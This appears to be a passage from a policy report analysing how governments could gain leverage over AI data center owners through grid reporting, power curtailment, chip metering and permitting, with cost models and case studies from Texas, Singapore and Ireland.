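The California bill, included in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, would come closest to closing the gap for off-grid sites, because fuel use shows roughly how much power a generator produced. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require data centers nationwide to report their energy and water use. PJM's registry, by contrast, was meant to let the grid operator cut off large users during shortages, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026).

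The reliability rules could be the most revealing. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM and NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, each sent FERC a proposal in November. Both worry about data centers suddenly switching from the grid to backup power, as about 1,500 megawatts of them did simultaneously in northern Virginia in July 2024 after a power line fault.

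Grid operators who want to prevent such events need to know how a site's demand changes from second to second. These changes can also indicate what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand rises and falls in a regular pattern. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings as a problem for the grid. Chips that answer users' questions don't usually work in step.

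An AI regulator with such data might be able to detect when a company was training a large model, and for how long. But companies are already smoothing the swings with batteries and software, partly because utilities ask them to, and that would hide the pattern. FERC also keeps much detailed grid information confidential to protect the grid from attack. Unless Congress gave AI officials a right to see the data, it would stay with people who have no reason to look for training runs.

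### Rules, budgets and the first figures

FERC must propose its rule on data center costs within three months of the act, by early March 2027, and finish it a year later. If Congress passes the exemption for communications services, the proposal will show whether FERC reads it broadly. It will also show whether data centers have to declare their main use. Requiring this declaration would give the federal government its first routine record of which large sites train AI models.

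Congress will decide how many people FERC can employ to write and enforce its rules. Fees on the energy industry cover the agency's costs, so a larger budget wouldn't add to the deficit. If FERC still has about 1,500 staff in 2028, it may meet its deadlines by adopting proposals that the industry wrote. The environmental agencies depend more on tax money, and their budgets will show whether Congress wants careful reviews or only quick ones.

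The first release of data under section 2114 will be useful to AI regulators if it lists large sites individually, is updated at least monthly, and includes power that companies generate themselves. Annual totals for each state would help officials plan the grid, but AI regulators could learn almost nothing from them about who is training which models.

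## Who depends on whom once the data centers are built

Even if a government knows which sites train large AI models and has a law that covers them, it still has to get their owners to obey. An owner can threaten to leave, cancel its next project or campaign against the law, and officials will take those threats more seriously if they need the owner more than the owner needs them.

Critics of fast-tracking think a government has the most bargaining power before data centers are built. According to an older theory, based on studies of mines and oil fields, its bargaining power grows afterwards.

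### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A copper company choosing between several poor countries can walk away from any of them, and it knows how to run a mine, while the host government does not. So the government offers low taxes. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise the tax, demand a share of the mine or seize all of it. Eden, Lenway and Schuler add in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004) that officials lose patience faster if the mine earns far more than anyone expected, or if local firms learn to do the work.

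The nationalizations of the early 1970s fit the theory. When Chile took over American-owned copper mines in 1971, Anaconda got no compensation. But Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, recovered nearly the full value of its investment.

Private power plants are a closer match for data centers because they are expensive, fixed in place and tied to a grid. Woodhouse's *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* studies the plants that private investors, usually foreign, built in more than fifty developing countries, mostly during a boom in the 1990s. Many sold their electricity to a state utility under long contracts. Stanford FSI's *NYU Journal of International Law & Politics publishes PESD study results* reports that key contracts of this kind often failed. After the Asian financial crisis, for example, Indonesia's state utility renegotiated or ended most of its contracts.

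Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power affected the terms these companies got, but it didn't automatically shift toward the government over time. In Mexico, it shifted toward foreign carmakers. The government was strongest when they wanted to enter the market. The companies gained power once they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers, and the promise of newer technology kept officials interested.

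Even oil companies sometimes won. When Canada tightened its terms in the 1980s, they moved drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and got the US government to take their side. Eden and colleagues report that most specialists had come to think the theory was out of date, and propose treating the relationship as a series of bargains that either side can win. Investors in some industries still seem to worry about the problem the theory describes. *Contracting with Whom?* (Bauerle Danzman 2016) argues from data on 114 developing countries that investment treaties attract the most money where a project depends longest on the state's promises.

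The owner of an AI data center can't move the buildings, just as a mine's owner can't move the mine. But it can move the chips, and it keeps bringing in new ones, much as the carmakers kept bringing new technology to their factories in Mexico.

### How a government comes to need the company

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments in market economies depend on businesses to invest. Officials who fear a slump will avoid policies that discourage investment, even if no company has threatened them.

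Local governments can come to depend on data centers for tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, gets a large part of its tax revenue from them. It taxes the computers as well as the buildings, so it would lose money if an owner removed its chips or stopped replacing them.

Jobs matter more during construction than afterwards. The campus planned at Paducah, Kentucky, for example, would have only about 600 permanent jobs. After construction ends, a governor who confronts the owner puts relatively few jobs at risk.

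AI companies gain more influence over national governments when economic growth depends on their spending. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The effect on American output is smaller, because the US imports much of the hardware. But this money goes into new equipment and sites, so companies can reduce growth by cancelling planned projects, without closing any data centers.

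The military's dependence on AI companies is harder to measure. The Justice Department cited national security when it tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines, yet the Pentagon was willing to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government can fight one supplier while others can replace it, but it would find it much harder to enforce a rule that stopped all of them at once.

### What the owner of a gigawatt site would put up with

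Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Its 3,557 server racks would cost about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in all.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure the gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to run the cooling and other equipment. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion. Close to a third of that goes to mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and cooling, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Combining Foxconn's total with Bernstein's figure for those systems gives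 a rough split:

| Part of the site | Cost | Can the owner move it? | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | $4 billion | No | Decades |
| Power and cooling equipment | $11 billion | Some of it, such as generators | Often 15 years or more |
| Server racks, including chips | $32 billion | Yes | About four to six years |

The last figure is the period over which Microsoft, Google and Oracle write off their AI servers, according to Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*.

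Now suppose the government imposes a new AI rule on this site. The owner can't get back what it spent on the buildings, so that money should not affect its decision. It will obey as long as

*yearly cost of the rule < site's revenue − running costs − what the chips would earn elsewhere*

*Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If that is a yearly price, an owner who rents out the whole site at $12 million per megawatt takes in $12 billion a year. Foxconn expects a power bill of $1.3 billion. Maintenance, staff and taxes might bring total running costs to $2 billion, leaving $10 billion.

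If no other site has spare power, the owner would earn nothing by moving the chips. So it would accept a rule that cost almost $10 billion a year, even if it would not have built the site had it known the rule was coming.

If another site is ready, the chips could earn the same $10 billion a year there, but the owner would have to pay for the new building and the move. A building with power and cooling would cost about $2 billion a year, at the rate Epoch AI uses to spread such costs. Suppose the racks have three years left, lose six months of work in the move, and cost $1 billion to ship and reinstall. The lost work would be worth $5 billion, so the move would cost $6 billion in total, or $2 billion a year. That would leave the owner $6 billion a year at the new site, so the owner would tolerate a rule that cost up to $4 billion a year at the old one.

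The limit falls again when the chips wear out, because the owner hasn't yet spent the money for new ones, which would cost about $8 billion a year by Epoch AI's method. With new chips, the old site would earn $2 billion a year, while a new site elsewhere would only break even.

| Situation | What the site earns | What the chips would earn elsewhere | Most the rule can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other site has power | $10 billion a year | Nothing | $10 billion a year |
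| Another site is ready | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| The owner must buy new chips | $2 billion, after paying for them | Nothing, after paying for them and a new building | $2 billion |

A rule that cost a data center's owner $3 billion a year might work for only a few years, because the owner would obey it until the chips wore out, then put the next set somewhere else or leave the building empty. In Vernon's theory, a mining company loses its bargaining power once, but a data center owner regains much of it every four to six years, when the chips need replacing.

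These results depend heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's model of a typical gigawatt site puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including the buildings. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. With $12 billion of annual revenue, an owner who expects the equipment to last seven years could comply with a rule that costs $2 billion a year and still make a profit, while one who expects three years would lose money even without the rule.

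Operators are less likely to move older chips, but those chips also bring in less money to cover the cost of regulation. In November 2026, chips released between 2020 and 2023 rented for a median of $1.60 an hour, compared with $5.45 for the newest, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. If a site full of old chips took in $4 billion a year, it would have $2 billion left after running costs. The chips would not earn enough to justify a move, but a rule that cost the site $3 billion a year would close it.

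Most AI rules now under discussion would cost far less than any of these limits. If outside tests of models cost $50 million a year, they would take less than half a percent of the site's revenue. Even a rule that shut the whole site for a month each year for inspections would cost about $1 billion.

The losses from a ban on large training runs are harder to estimate. The landlord could rent the chips for other work, so it might lose little. The AI developer might lose its lead over competitors, which could be worth more than the data center. Tunguz quotes an estimate that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, about four times what this landlord gets. A developer earning that much would pay a great deal to keep its computing capacity, but it would also spend heavily to fight the ban.

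The formula also assumes that an owner can escape the rule by moving its chips to another country. That doesn't work if the rule applies to the model wherever it runs, as the EU's AI Act does. To escape the Act, a developer would have to give up its European customers.

Officials will usually demand much less than existing data center owners would tolerate, because companies that have not built yet can see how those owners are treated. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center, measured by power capacity, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site in twenty months will have four times the capacity of today's largest. A government that demanded as much as existing owners would tolerate might soon be regulating only a small share of the industry.

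### Power, chips and room to grow

Electricity gives governments their most direct control over a data center that is already running. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new customers that need at least 75 megawatts. Before connecting, they must pay $100,000 toward a grid study and disclose whether they are considering similar projects in the state that might replace the one under study, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.

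The Texas law also lets the state cut off data centers' power in an emergency. The grid operator, ERCOT, first uses the reserves it can buy on the market. It can then have the utility order large customers with backup generators to run the generators or use less power. If the shortage forces wider blackouts, utilities can also cut power to large sites that connected after 2025, unless those sites provide a critical service.

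Texas has applied a stricter version to data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. The developer Crusoe wanted to connect a 260-megawatt AI data center, planned with Google, to the grid through a wind farm's connection. In July 2026, the state's utility commission approved the plan on condition that the data center disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency order, without being paid to do so, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Crusoe objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission considered this a commercial risk that the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

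The order also binds future owners, and the commission must review its terms after three to five years. That is about how long the chips last, so the state can reconsider the terms around the time the owner decides whether to replace the chips.

The commission can impose these conditions only to keep the grid reliable, so it couldn't disconnect a site because its tenant refused a safety test. But the legislature could add that power, and the sites would already have the equipment to shut down within half an hour. A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection would escape the shutdown rule. Crusoe's wider site includes 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines, and White & Case suggests that the rule could encourage more developers to leave the grid.

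The governor's August 2026 audit shows how much Texas can get from companies that still need a grid connection. Most companies had ignored an earlier state survey. Under the audit, projects that withheld information about their owners, finances, water use or effect on the community could lose access to the grid, Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The energy research firm BNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026).

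Within a week, a growing group of operators had committed to the governor's standards (Patel, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, 2026). ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). By mid-November, state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). The threat worked quickly, but only against companies still waiting for approval, because data centers that were already connected had little to fear from it.

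Governments could also impose conditions when data centers buy new chips. If Congress required a metering device in every AI chip sold from 2029, most large sites would have the devices by about 2035, without modifying existing servers. Ansari describes one design in which each chip has a usage allowance that runs down as it computes, so the owner would need a new authorization to continue. Nobody has built a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. The US also has no general license for domestic purchases of AI chips, so Congress would have to create one.

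Large sites also grow in stages, and each stage may need new permits, power or land. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to start running in January 2028, with no clear date for the last. Local officials still couldn't demand a model test in return for approving another building, but they could refuse to approve it. In September 2026, even the board of Loudoun County, which depends on its existing data centers, voted to pause new data center applications, according to DCD. The pause doesn't affect the existing centers.

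### Does strictness send compute abroad?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive data centers overseas. The Institute for Progress fears that the United States may lose frontier computing simply by building too slowly.

So far, most AI compute has stayed in a few places. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, project that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific will host more than 90 percent of the leading companies' AI computing capacity. Epoch AI surveyed large chip clusters in 2025 and found that about three-quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China.

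Operators can move chips abroad quickly when they have to. In the spring of 2021, China hosted more than 40 percent of the world's bitcoin mining, by the University of Cambridge's estimates. The government then banned mining, and by July the measured share was close to zero. Miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. By September, about a fifth of the world's mining was taking place covertly in China, and total mining power worldwide had recovered by the end of the year.

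But bitcoin machines need little more than cheap power and an ordinary internet connection, while the newest AI racks need liquid cooling, very fast networks and a building designed to hold their weight. China's ban also left miners no legal way to keep operating there, whereas most AI rules would let an owner stay and pay the cost of complying.

Cheaper sites exist abroad. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, modeled construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and the effect of sending computing work to places with plenty of energy instead of expanding crowded grids. In their model, this cut construction costs by 44 to 47 percent and energy costs by 17 to 20 percent. The most favorable locations were Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

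Those percentages overstate the saving on a whole site, because chips cost the same almost everywhere. For the gigawatt site, a 45 percent saving on $15 billion of buildings and equipment comes to about $0.9 billion a year, and the energy saving to about $0.2 billion. Together they equal 9 percent of the site's revenue. If companies have mostly passed up savings of that size, a rule that cost $1 billion a year might not drive them out either. The comparison is rough, because Qu and colleagues calculated a global average and American sites may have less to gain from moving.

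Each destination has drawbacks. A 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China, compared with $4 billion in the United States, but export controls leave Chinese sites with less efficient chips, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Since 2023, sending advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates has generally required a US license, so Washington could stop an American company from moving there. War is also a risk in the Gulf. An April 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Canada and the Nordic countries are safer, but their governments may adopt strict AI rules.

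Singapore and Ireland offer the best evidence on what happens when a government refuses new data centers. Both acted to protect their electricity supply, not to control AI.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity by 2020, and it had little land for new power plants. The government resumed approvals in 2022 with a competition for about 60 megawatts, in which companies had to show high energy efficiency and a benefit to the economy. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, including Microsoft and Equinix. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more, again with efficiency standards. Companies came back on stricter terms, but the capacity awarded in 2023 was small.

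Much of the demand went just across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021 and more than 1,000 by 2024, counting sites planned or under construction. In 2024 Johor set up a committee to vet data centers, which rejected about three in ten applications in its first months.

Ireland's pause was narrower. In late 2021, the grid operator stopped offering new connections to data centers around Dublin, and it expected the pause to last until 2028. Developers that already had contracts kept building. Data centers used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Some developers tried to connect to the gas network and generate their own power. The Irish press reported in 2022 that Amazon and Microsoft were looking at London, Frankfurt and Madrid for projects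 they had planned in Dublin.

In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator set terms for reopening to new data centers. Each must provide generators or batteries that can match its demand and, after a grace period, cover 80 percent of its yearly electricity use with new renewable power from Ireland. These conditions are expensive, but Chen and colleagues project that Ireland will be among the largest hubs in 2030, with data centers using the equivalent of nearly half of local generation. However, they did not test the new terms in their model.

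The two pauses support part of the companies' warning, since new projects did go elsewhere, mostly to the nearest place with power and good connections to the same customers. But existing data centers stayed, and those in Ireland used more electricity every year. Developers have more choice over where to put a frontier training site than they had with most of these data centers, because it doesn't need to be near its users. But it is also much larger, which limits that choice, because few places can supply a gigawatt soon.

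### The missing test

No government has yet imposed an expensive AI rule on data centers that were already running. Singapore and Ireland restricted new data centers. Texas can cut power to running ones, but only to protect the grid. The European Commission's powers over AI models are only a few months old.

A useful test would need a rule that costs data center owners at least $1 billion a year per gigawatt, since compliance with a cheaper rule would show only that companies obey when it is easy. A cap on the size of training runs might cost AI developers enough. The rule would also have to apply to some sites and not to similar ones elsewhere, so that researchers could separate its effect from a general slump in AI spending.

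The first year would show whether owners complied and whether officials gave in to pressure from investors, the military or other parts of government. If the worked example is roughly right, few chips would leave then. The more important evidence would come four to six years later, when owners decided where to put their next chips. Researchers could watch much of this from outside. Epoch AI already tracks 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, partly by satellite. The images would show if a site stopped expanding or ran less of its cooling equipment.
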